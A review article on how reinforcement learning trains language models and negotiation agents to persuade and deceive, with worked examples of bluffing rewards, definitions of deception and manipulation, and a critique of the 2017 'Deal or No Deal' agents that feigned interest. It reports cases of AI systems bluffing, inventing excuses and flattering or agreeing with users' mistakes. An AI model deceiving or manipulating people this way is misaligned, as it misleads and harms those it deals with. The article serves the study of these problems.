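# Training language models to deceive and persuade with reinforcement learning: the research since 2017

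## How reinforcement learning trains a speaker

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Since 2017 researchers have applied it to agents and language models that send messages to people or to other models, with a reward that depends on what the recipient believes, approves of or does. Some of these models learned to deceive although nobody had asked them to, beginning with the negotiation agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Other researchers set out to train models to persuade, and in 2025 some researchers claimed that such training can teach a model to manipulate another model's internal beliefs.

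The persuader, also called the sender, speaker or liar, is the model being trained. The listener, also called the receiver or persuadee, is the person or model whose reaction determines the reward.

### The policy gradient

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action an agent can take in a given situation. In a language model, the policy is a neural network, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an episode in ordinary chat training consists of one prompt and one reply, with a single reward for the whole reply. A negotiation is a longer episode, in which the listener's turns come between the model's.

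Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the network's weights so that this average rises fastest. The simplest algorithm that follows it, REINFORCE, lets the persuader produce an output $y$, collects the reward $R$, subtracts a baseline $b$ (often the average reward so far) and changes the weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

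$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to $y$. An output that earned more than the baseline becomes more likely, in proportion to the surplus. An output that earned less becomes rarer.

The algorithm can train a persuader from conversations and their rewards alone, without a theory of the listener. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the persuader's probabilities for its own words and the listener's probabilities for the replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the listener's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the persuader's weights. This matters for persuasion because the persuader can learn to exploit a weakness in its listener that no one has ever described.

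Suppose a persuader is selling a used bicycle whose gears slip. With probability 0.9 it admits the fault, and the sale brings a reward of 5. With probability 0.1 it bluffs that the gears are sound, and the sale brings 8. The average reward is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3. The network gives each message a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a message's logit is then the message's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For the bluff that gives 0.1 × (8 − 5.3) = 0.27, which equals 0.1 × 0.9 × (8 − 5). For the honest message it gives −0.27.

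If each update moves the logits by exactly the gradient, the probability of a bluff rises from 10 percent to 16, then to 30, then to 60. No one asked the model to bluff, and the calculation doesn't record which of the two messages is false. If the honest message earned a reward of 8 and the bluff 5, the same arithmetic would train the model not to bluff.

The size of the gradient also depends on how often the model initially bluffs. At a starting probability of 0.001, the gradient is only 0.003, and the persuader cannot be rewarded for a message it never produces. In their own setting, Lewis and colleagues saw that a model that imitates mostly honest people gives deceptive sentences a low probability, even though such sentences may earn a high reward.

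The baseline leaves the average gradient at 0.27 but cuts the variance of single updates to about a tenth. Without it, every honest sale lowers the bluff's logit by 0.5 and every bluff raises it by 7.2. With a baseline of 5.3, an honest sale raises it by 0.03 and a bluff raises it by 2.43. Plain REINFORCE also gives every token in an output the same credit. When a conversation containing one lie ends well, the greeting becomes more likely along with the lie, and only a comparison over many conversations separates their effects.

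### Refinements and the closeness penalty

Most later work uses descendants of REINFORCE. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) to take several training steps on the same batch of outputs without ruining the policy. PPO divides an output's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the bicycle bluff started with a probability of 0.1, the incentive to raise it would end at 0.12 for the current batch, and the next batch could raise it to 0.144. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit. PPO normally also trains a second network to predict rewards and uses those predictions as the baseline.

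Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does not use that second network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of nine honest sales and one bluff, the bluff scores (8 − 5.3) / 0.9 = 3 and each honest message scores −0.33. A group of ten honest sales provides no reward signal, since every message earns the average reward.

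Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on a record of old interactions, such as a log of sales chats and their prices, so people don't have to talk with a partly trained persuader. But its reward estimates are unreliable for messages that are not in the log, so many offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

In self-play, an agent practises against a copy of itself. Lewis and colleagues used the term loosely, for practice against a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed while the other model trains. They froze one model because updating both made the models' language drift away from human language.

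Many rewards need human judgement, but people cannot rate every output during training. Developers therefore show raters pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model gives the two outputs scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the probability that a rater prefers the first is usually modelled as $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$. Training a language model to raise such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the learned score as a surrogate objective, and training can raise this score without producing outputs that people would judge to be better.

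Partly for that reason, RLHF usually reduces the reward by a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the new policy's outputs. Lambert shows that the best policy under this trade-off multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the output's reward, and rescales so that the total is one.

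With a β of 1, the bicycle seller bluffs in 69 percent of sales. The rate falls to 23 percent with a β of 3 and 13 percent with a β of 10. A strong KL penalty can hold bluffing close to its starting rate of 10 percent, but no finite β brings it all the way back as long as bluffing earns more reward than telling the truth. The penalty also protects honesty only to the extent that the starting model was honest. PPO's clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. Lambert also notes that training for reasoning now often drops the KL penalty.

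### Outcome, approval and belief rewards

Research on persuasion and deception uses three main kinds of reward, which differ in how the truth can affect the size of the reward.

An outcome reward scores the result of an interaction, such as the price of the bicycle, the points from a negotiation or a win in a game. Whether a statement is true affects the reward only if it changes that result. Suppose the buyer takes a test ride with probability $q$, finds the fault and walks away, leaving the seller with nothing. The bluff's average reward is then 8 × (1 − $q$), so the gradient favours honesty, which earns 5, only when $q$ exceeds 3/8. Detection therefore has to be frequent enough, and reduce the reward enough, to outweigh the gain from bluffing. A designer can also subtract a fixed penalty for false statements, but only if a person or system can recognise them during training.

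An approval reward scores how highly a human or model evaluator rates the output, so truth affects the reward through the evaluator's checking. Even an evaluator told to reward accuracy may reward output that only appears accurate. Suppose raters compare an honest sales pitch for a bicycle with a confident false one, and cannot ride the bicycle themselves. If they prefer the false pitch 70 percent of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices scores it about 0.85 higher, and training pushes the language model towards it. Raters who had ridden the bicycle might prefer the honest pitch. The reward model learns from the raters' choices and has no other information about the bicycle.

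A belief reward scores the belief shift, which is the listener's probability for some claim after the messages minus the probability before them. Suppose the claim is that a bicycle's gears are sound, and the buyer starts at 0.5. A bluff that lifts the buyer to 0.8 earns the seller 0.3, and a confession that drops the buyer to 0.1 earns −0.4. The reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, unless the designer always chooses the correct answer as the target, so that the persuader earns its reward by making the listener more accurate. Even then, the reward doesn't depend on whether the argument is honest. A seller with a good bicycle could earn more by inventing a recent service than by describing the gears. The designer also has to measure the probabilities, either by asking the listener or, when the listener is a model, by reading the probability it gives to an answer.

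*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, names click-through rates, user sentiment and agreement in conversation as feedback that developers could use to optimise a persuader quickly. These correspond roughly to outcome, approval and belief rewards. The review also suggests that a model trained on such feedback might find persuasive methods its developers do not understand, much as game-playing systems came to play Go better than the people who built them. This is a conjecture, and it needs support from experiments with listeners.

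In mathematics training, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses the correctness of the answer as its only outcome reward, so a wrong answer cannot earn the reward by being convincing. In persuasion, by contrast, few topics have an answer key, and where one exists the designer has to choose to use it in the reward.

### Training methods that are easy to confuse with reinforcement learning

A model can write persuasively without being rewarded for persuasion. Jones and Bergen distinguish three sources of persuasive behaviour: examples in the pre-training text, rewards from developers in later training, and instructions in the prompt. The distinction matters because many systems that papers present as trained persuaders learned from examples or preference pairs, or got their results by selecting among several outputs.

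Prompting does not change a model's weights. An instruction to get the highest possible price may well make the bicycle seller bluff more often, but only while the instruction is in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to predict the next token in example texts. If two in ten of the example sales contain a bluff, the model moves towards bluffing in two sales out of ten, regardless of what those bluffs earned. The reward can still affect the result if the developer kept only the profitable conversations as examples.

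Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, by widening the gap between their probabilities relative to the starting model. It needs no separate reward model. Lambert classes it as an alternative to reinforcement learning and reports that it tends to perform slightly worse in controlled comparisons. In standard DPO, the pairs are fixed before training, and other models may have written them, so a model trained to persuade can't try new bluffs during training and get feedback on whether they work. Online variants are closer to reinforcement learning because they generate and judge new outputs during training.

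Picking the best of several samples does not change the model, but it can still have a large effect on buyers. If a seller model bluffs in 10 percent of its messages and writes five, the probability that at least one is a bluff is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A scorer that favors bluffs because they sell better will therefore send one that often. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the chosen messages, the method is called rejection sampling. This is close to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own outputs and a reward determines which ones.

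There is some evidence that the training method affects how well a model applies what it learned to new situations. Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Accuracy per step on the changed task started at 80.8 percent, then rose to 91.8 percent with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3 percent with supervised fine-tuning. If the same were true of persuasion, a model trained on rewards would carry its persuasive habits into unfamiliar conversations more readily than one trained on scripts, but the experiment did not involve a listener who had something at stake.

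## What counts as persuasion, deception and manipulation

Whether a bicycle seller trained to bluff has learned to deceive depends on the definition of deception, and researchers use several. Jones and Bergen define the main terms as nested categories. Influence is any change that one agent causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through the other's thinking and that the other could in principle resist, which excludes force. It is rational persuasion if it works openly, through reasons and evidence, and manipulation if it works covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Deception is manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs.

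Economists often define persuasion more narrowly. Kamenica (2019) defines it as influencing behaviour by providing information, which excludes changing people's incentives or making an action easier. Offering a buyer a test ride can therefore count as persuasion, unlike offering a discount.

### Persuading without lying

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a speaker can influence a listener who is fully rational and knows what the speaker wants. The listener is Bayesian, meaning she revises her probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants.

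In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if she believes the probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, such as which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the result honestly. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth.

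The prosecutor can do better with a flawed test. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also, with probability $x$, for an innocent one. After a report of "guilty", the judge's probability of guilt is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

This is at least 0.5 when $x$ is at most 3/7. At $x = 3/7$ the test reports "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge convicts every time it does. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts.) Out of 100 defendants she convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent.

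No honest test can make the judge convict more than 60 percent of the time. A Bayesian listener's probabilities after the evidence, averaged over everything the evidence might have shown, must equal her probability before it. If the judge convicts with probability $p$, her probability of guilt is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so the average is at least 0.5$p$. Since the average must equal 0.3, $p$ cannot exceed 0.6.

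Nobody lies in this example. The judge knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, and she is right to put the probability of guilt at 0.5 when the test result is "guilty". But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts any more accurate. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. A speaker can therefore persuade honestly without helping the listener make a better decision.

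The result depends on the prosecutor being unable to distort or hide the report. If the prosecutor could do so, they would report "guilty" every time, and a judge who knew this would ignore the reports. A language model that writes free text can usually distort or hide what it reports, since nothing binds it to be honest.

Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian persuasion is deception. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), which trains persuaders in environments built on the theory, describes it as working "without resorting to deception". The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of deception. This seems to conflict with the survey's own definition, which requires the listener's belief to differ from the speaker's, because the prosecutor and the judge see the same evidence and end up with the same belief.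 Cheng and You's description also needs a caveat, because their persuader learns the true state before it writes and its reward depends on the stance the listener then takes, so the reward does not enforce honest reporting.

### What belief shift measures

The belief shift, or the change in the listener's probability for a claim, does not measure whether the claim is true, so the same shift can describe teaching or deceiving. In the earlier example, the buyer's probability that the gears are sound rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8. The squared error of that belief falls from 0.25 to 0.04 if the gears are sound, but rises to 0.64 if they slip.

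One remedy is belief misalignment, a measure that *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai et al., 2025) uses to compare the listener's belief with the facts. It separates messages that inform from messages that mislead, but it doesn't show whether the speaker was honest. With the flawed test, the judge's probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for 30 innocent people, even though the prosecutor reported every result truthfully.

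The rule about averages also limits the average reward a persuader can get for shifting a listener's belief. In the prosecutor's case, the shift towards guilt is +0.2 with probability 0.6 and −0.3 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. The same holds for any Bayesian listener who starts with the right base rate and knows how the speaker chooses messages. So if a persuader argues for guilt in every case and raises the listener's belief on average, the listener must be misjudging something, perhaps the base rate or how the speaker chooses messages. The persuader need not have lied, because a listener can also overreact to honest evidence. If the designer has the persuader argue only for true claims, the average shift can be positive without any such mistake.

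### Deception with and without intent

An earlier survey also called *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to reach some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs must follow a regular pattern rather than arise by accident, and the pattern must serve something other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. An observer can check these conditions from the outside, and the speaker needs neither beliefs of its own nor a goal of creating false ones. By this definition, the bicycle seller deceives once training has made bluffing regular.

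The definition in Chen and colleagues' survey also leaves out intent. A message is deceptive if it leads the listener to a belief that differs from the speaker's, the listener then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the speaker. The listener's belief is compared with the speaker's, not with the facts, so applying the definition to a language model requires first finding out what the model believes, which is itself disputed.

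Francis Rhys Ward, a researcher at Imperial College London, and his co-authors make intent central to deception. In their definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. They express this definition using structural causal games, which are diagrams of what causes what, with a node for each agent's decision and each agent's payoff. These diagrams let researchers ask what an agent would have done if some part of the situation had been fixed in advance.

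Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use that idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend the loss of the car, even if he foresees it, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

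The bicycle seller gets 8 by bluffing and 5 by answering honestly. If the buyer were certain to believe that the gears are sound whatever the seller said, and the price depended only on that belief, an honest answer would also bring in 8 and bluffing would have no advantage. A seller who bluffs because the buyer's belief raises the price intends the false belief as a means to that price. If the seller also knows that the gears slip, the bluff is deception in Ward's sense.

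### Manipulation and its four axes

Manipulation, unlike deception, does not require a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of manipulation and described four axes along which existing definitions vary.

A system has an **incentive** to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

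**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. There is no agreed way to measure this, but a definition that left out intent would also cover a system that tried a harmful message once while exploring and never repeated it.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. It is unclear how much the person has to know. For example, a shopper may know that a chatbot is selling something without knowing that its developers trained it on thousands of earlier sales.

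**Harm.** One can call an influence harmful if the person would have been better off without it. To judge this, one must decide how the person would have changed anyway and which changes are bad. People disagree about both in politics. Some manipulation may help, such as making registration the default on an organ donor form, which raises registrations because people rarely change defaults.

Like Jones and Bergen, Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. For a persuader trained with reinforcement learning, incentive is the easiest of the four axes to establish, because the designer wrote the reward. Establishing the other three requires evidence about the model or the people it talks to.

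### Four hard cases

It is unclear whether a poker bluff counts as deception when both players expect bluffing. If a player who bets has a strong hand two times out of three, and the opponent knows this, the opponent assigns a probability of 2/3 to a strong hand each time the player bets. That estimate is right over many hands, though it is a poor guess when the player is bluffing. Park and colleagues count the bluffs of Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, as deception. The bluff could also be deception under Ward's definition, but only if assigning a probability of 2/3 amounts to believing that the hand is strong. If it doesn't, the opponent has no false belief, and it is hard to see how either definition applies. The bluff is also a poor fit for manipulation, because both players agreed to a game in which people bluff, so if deception has to be a kind of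 manipulation, the bluff may be neither.

True statements can also mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. If you conclude that the flight is dangerous, you have been misled. A definition that only covers false statements misses this. Ward's definition covers it if the speaker wants you to reach that conclusion but doesn't believe it, and Park and colleagues' covers it if the speaker regularly misleads people this way for some purpose other than accuracy. Penalizing false statements in training can therefore leave the incentive to mislead in place. For example, a seller penalized for falsely saying that the gears are sound can still mislead a buyer by saying, truthfully, that a mechanic serviced them in spring.

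The definitions differ most on false claims that the speaker believes. Under Ward's definition, these are never deception. Park and colleagues count language models that repeat common misconceptions as deceptive, on the grounds that such models pursue imitation rather than truth. Jones and Bergen call invented facts of this kind non-strategic deception, though they concede that "misleading output" might be a better name. They reserve "strategic deception" for models that mislead selectively, when a reward or an instruction favours it. Chen and colleagues treat an invented citation as an error unless the model produces it more often when it brings a benefit, keeps doing so in similar contexts, and thereby changes what listeners do. Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern from an honest mistake. If a sales model wrongly believes a bicycle is new and buyers pay more when told so, training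 makes the claim more frequent. The claim then meets all of Chen and colleagues' listed criteria for strategy but fails their formal definition, because the buyer's belief matches the model's.

Flattery can influence people without changing their beliefs. Suppose a buyer enjoys a compliment and pays more for a bicycle, though their opinion of the bicycle hasn't changed. This isn't deception under either main definition, because the buyer's beliefs haven't shifted and they hold no new false belief. It can still be manipulation if the compliment exploits a weakness the buyer doesn't notice. A reward based on the outcome would reinforce the flattery, but a reward based on the buyer's belief about the gears would not.

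Agreeing with a user's mistake is a closely related case. Park and colleagues call it sycophantic deception, although the user already held the false belief. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a philosophical tradition, going back to Chisholm and Feehan in 1977, in which letting someone continue in a false belief can also be deception.

### Whether a trained network can intend anything

What counts as persuasion, deception or manipulation depends largely on whether a network can have intentions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions, or can make assertions.

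*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the sceptical side with a program that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the program's output says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether the output says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output says it will trade and will not admit it. This reads like a plan to deceive, although nothing in the program connects the concealment to the trade or to the user. Shkolnikov therefore holds that deception requires an intent to mislead and to achieve an objective, though the objective may come from outside the system.

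A persuader trained with reinforcement learning differs from the coins because buyers' false beliefs are part of the reason it bluffs. Buyers who believed the bluff paid more, so training made it frequent. That explains how the model came to bluff, but the finished network might still output "the gears are sound" to any buyer without representing what that buyer knows.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute warn against overlooking simpler explanations of apparent scheming. They compare research on scheming by AI systems with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky produced a sequence of 16 signs that mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Enthusiasts took such sequences for sentences, until the psychologist Herb Terrace considered that the animals might simply be signing until the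 food came. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions and for less mentalistic language where the evidence does not support it, but they don't claim that AI systems cannot scheme.

Park and colleagues answer the sceptics with functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On some versions, a system has a goal if assigning it that goal explains its behaviour well. Their example is CICERO, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. After a ten-minute outage, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues explain the message by a goal of winning through trust. One message is weak evidence for that goal, since a model trained on human chat could produce the excuse simply because people make such excuses. Park and colleagues also concede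 that other functionalists require internal representations of the right kind. They argue that even if a model merely plays a deceptive role, it can still do harm. This is a good reason to study the behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether the model intends to deceive.

Ward and colleagues try to make the question testable. In their behavioural version of the definition, an experimenter guarantees an outcome in advance and watches whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the end of a level. One agent had only seen the coin there during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

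We could run the same experiment on the bicycle seller by telling the model that the buyer is already convinced the gears are sound, then seeing whether it still bluffs. If it does, the bluff looks like a habit. Shkolnikov uses a similar criterion, under which a model's preference for a falsehood counts as sensitive to deception if it changes with the advantage of misleading the listener. Shkolnikov tested two families of open-weight models in guessing games and simulated stock trading, and the results were mixed. Some behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that others had proposed for it, while in some cases the listener's knowledge did affect the model's preference for deceiving.

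The behavioural test can also find intent where there is none. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn this. More likely, the added sentence made the request look dangerous. Changing what a model is told about its listener can also change how it interprets the rest of the situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the related problem that context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. The same paper holds that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone.

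If deception requires beliefs and language models have none, then no trained persuader deceives, however many people it misinforms, and only the people who built or used it can be deceivers. Under Ward's definition, a persuader deceives if it says something it does not believe, and says it because of what the listener will come to believe. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a persuader deceives if it regularly creates false beliefs in the course of earning its reward. An experiment showing that training made listeners' beliefs less accurate can establish deception in Park and colleagues' sense. To establish it in Ward's sense, the experiment would also have to vary what the listener already believes and find out what the model itself takes to be true.

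## Deceptive offers in negotiation agents

In a negotiation, the persuader is rewarded for the outcome and can misrepresent how much it wants each item, which the other side can't see. Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech built a small negotiation task and reported that their agents had "learnt to deceive" just by trying to score points. Most of their published results concern how well the agents bargained, and they give much less evidence of deceit.

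### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and must agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. They chat in free text until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each enters the division separately. Both score zero if the entries differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

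The researchers collected examples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where they paid workers $0.15 per conversation, plus $0.05 for a maximum score. This produced 5,808 conversations over 2,236 combinations of items and values. The workers reached a deal 80.1 percent of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The first agent only imitated these workers. It was a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Given one player's values, it learned to predict the words of both players and then the final division. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

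Lewis and colleagues improved on the imitation model in two ways. First, they used the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE to train one copy of the model on the points it scored in 4,086 simulated negotiations with a frozen copy. After every four REINFORCE updates, they gave the copy in training one round of imitation training to keep its English from degrading.

The second was planning, which doesn't change the model's weights. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten candidate messages. For each draft, it simulates the rest of the negotiation five times, using its own predictions of what both sides will write, and averages its final scores. It then sends the draft with the highest average. Planning can be added to either the imitation model or the agent trained with reinforcement learning.

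### Scores against the imitation model and against people

The researchers tested all four combinations on items and values that the agents had not seen in training. The human players were told that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to notice that they were not. In each pair of scores below, the agent's score comes first. Failed negotiations count as zero, except in columns that cover only completed deals.

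| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deals with imitation model | Score against people | Deals with people | Score against people, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
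| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 5.4 to 7.1 against the imitation model, which was also its training partner, but lowered it from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. Adding reinforcement learning to planning also lowered the score against people, from 5.2 to 4.6. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the imitation agent in negotiations with humans. This is true of completed deals and of the margin over the human partner, but not of the average score, which the training was meant to raise.

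The agents lost points because people walked away. Agents with reinforcement learning or planning tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often took zero points rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. The agent with both methods outscored its human partners (4.6 to 4.2), mainly because people scored so much less against it than the 5.8 they had scored against the imitation agent.

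Some of the improvement came from finding more efficient deals rather than from pressure or deceit. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less. Of the deals people made with the imitation agent, 66.2 percent were Pareto optimal, compared with 82.4 percent of those they made with the agent that used both methods.

### Why feigned interest pays

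In the deceit that Lewis and colleagues describe, the agent feigns interest in something worthless to it, then gives it up as if making a concession. Their example has four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 to the agent, which used both methods, and everything else was worth nothing. Each book was worth 1 to the human, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The agent offered the ball in return for everything else. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The human accepted, and the agent scored 10 to the human's 6.

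Asking for the books might help the agent if the human refuses any deal that seems to leave the agent better off than him. A human who knew the agent's values would see that both hats are worth 10 to the agent, while the books and the ball are worth 6 to him. He could hold out for one of the hats along with the books and the ball, which would give him 8 and the agent 5.

But the opening demand suggests that the agent wants the books too. The human might guess that the agent values each hat at 3, each book at 1 and the ball at 0, which also adds up to 10. Giving up both hats would then look to him like an even split, with 6 points each, and the agent would seem to have sacrificed books worth 4 points. If they took one hat each, the agent would seem to get 3 points and he would get 8, which he can hardly demand as fair. The false guess makes him willing to give up both hats, so the agent scores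 10 instead of 5.

Asking for too much can also end the negotiation. If the feint fails to get a deal with probability $w$ and otherwise earns 10 points, its average reward is 10(1 − $w$), which is more than the 5 earned honestly when $w$ is below one half. The agent with both methods failed to reach a deal in 5.6 percent of negotiations with the imitation model and 42.8 percent of those with people. If feints failed at those rates, they would earn about 9.4 points against the imitation model and 5.7 against people. An agent trained with a partner who rarely walks away will therefore overestimate the feint's reward against people.

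### How strong the evidence for learned deceit is

Lewis and colleagues say they found "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but they print only one and give no count. Because every conversation comes with both players' values, one could count the cases where a player asks for an item worth nothing to them and later concedes it. That count would need to be compared with counts for the imitation model and the human workers, because an agent that made little use of its own values would sometimes ask for worthless items by mistake, and some of those mistakes would look like feigned interest.

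The agent did not always feign interest when it could have. In another printed conversation, the agent, again using both methods, valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. It opened by offering the balls in exchange for the book and the hat, openly showing what it wanted, and still ended with all 10 points.

It is also unclear whether the feint in the first example helped the agent. The human might have agreed at once to a plain request for the hats, since the deal gave him 6 points and workers averaged 6.0 with each other. Testing this would require replaying the negotiation many times with and without the feint.

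The agent may have learned to feign interest from the workers. Lewis and colleagues describe the workers as generally honest but don't report a measurement, and the bonus for a maximum score gave the workers a reason to feign interest too. In the printed example, the human rejects the ball, saying it is "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points to him. He may have meant that the ball alone wasn't enough, but taken literally, his statement was the only false one in the conversation. The agent made an offer that it would presumably have honoured, and made no claim about what the books were worth.

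The planner also depends on what the agent would already write, since it can only choose among the agent's ten drafts. Frequent feints would suggest that the agent already produced them fairly often before planning. The example can't show whether the agent learned to do this by imitating people or through reinforcement learning, because it was trained with both.

The same agent also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest the agent had learned that such openings make acceptance more likely, because in the human data they usually came at the end of a conversation, where the other player rarely bargained further. The agent could learn this from how the text tends to continue, without any idea of what anyone believes. Feigned interest could have the same, simpler explanation if concessions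 in the human data were often followed by "Deal".

Lewis and colleagues set a higher standard for deceit, calling it a complex skill that requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. Their planner simulates the partner's words, but they did not check whether the network represents the partner's beliefs. They also didn't ask the human players what they thought the books were worth to the agent, so the example doesn't establish that a player held a false belief, which Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires.

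Under Ward's definition, whether the demand is deceptive also depends on why the agent made it. To test this, one could fix the partner's belief about the agent's values, leave the partner otherwise free to bargain, and see whether the planner still prefers to ask for the books. If it did, the false belief would not be its reason for asking. The 2017 experiment shows only that an outcome reward can favour demands that misrepresent what an agent wants, and that nothing in the reward discourages them.

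### From words to moves, and from items to prices

Later researchers mostly worked on making such agents train better. Reinforcement learning on single words tends to ruin an agent's English, and it spreads the credit for a successful deal over every word. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) splits each reply into two steps. One part of the network picks a latent action, a code whose meaning the network learns from the human conversations, and another part turns the code into words. Reinforcement learning then changes only the part that picks the code.

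Training on latent actions greatly reduces the number of choices that share the credit for a deal. The workers' conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or about 50 words, half of them from each player. An agent trained on words therefore has to divide the credit among about 25 choices, while an agent that chooses one latent action per turn divides it among three or four.

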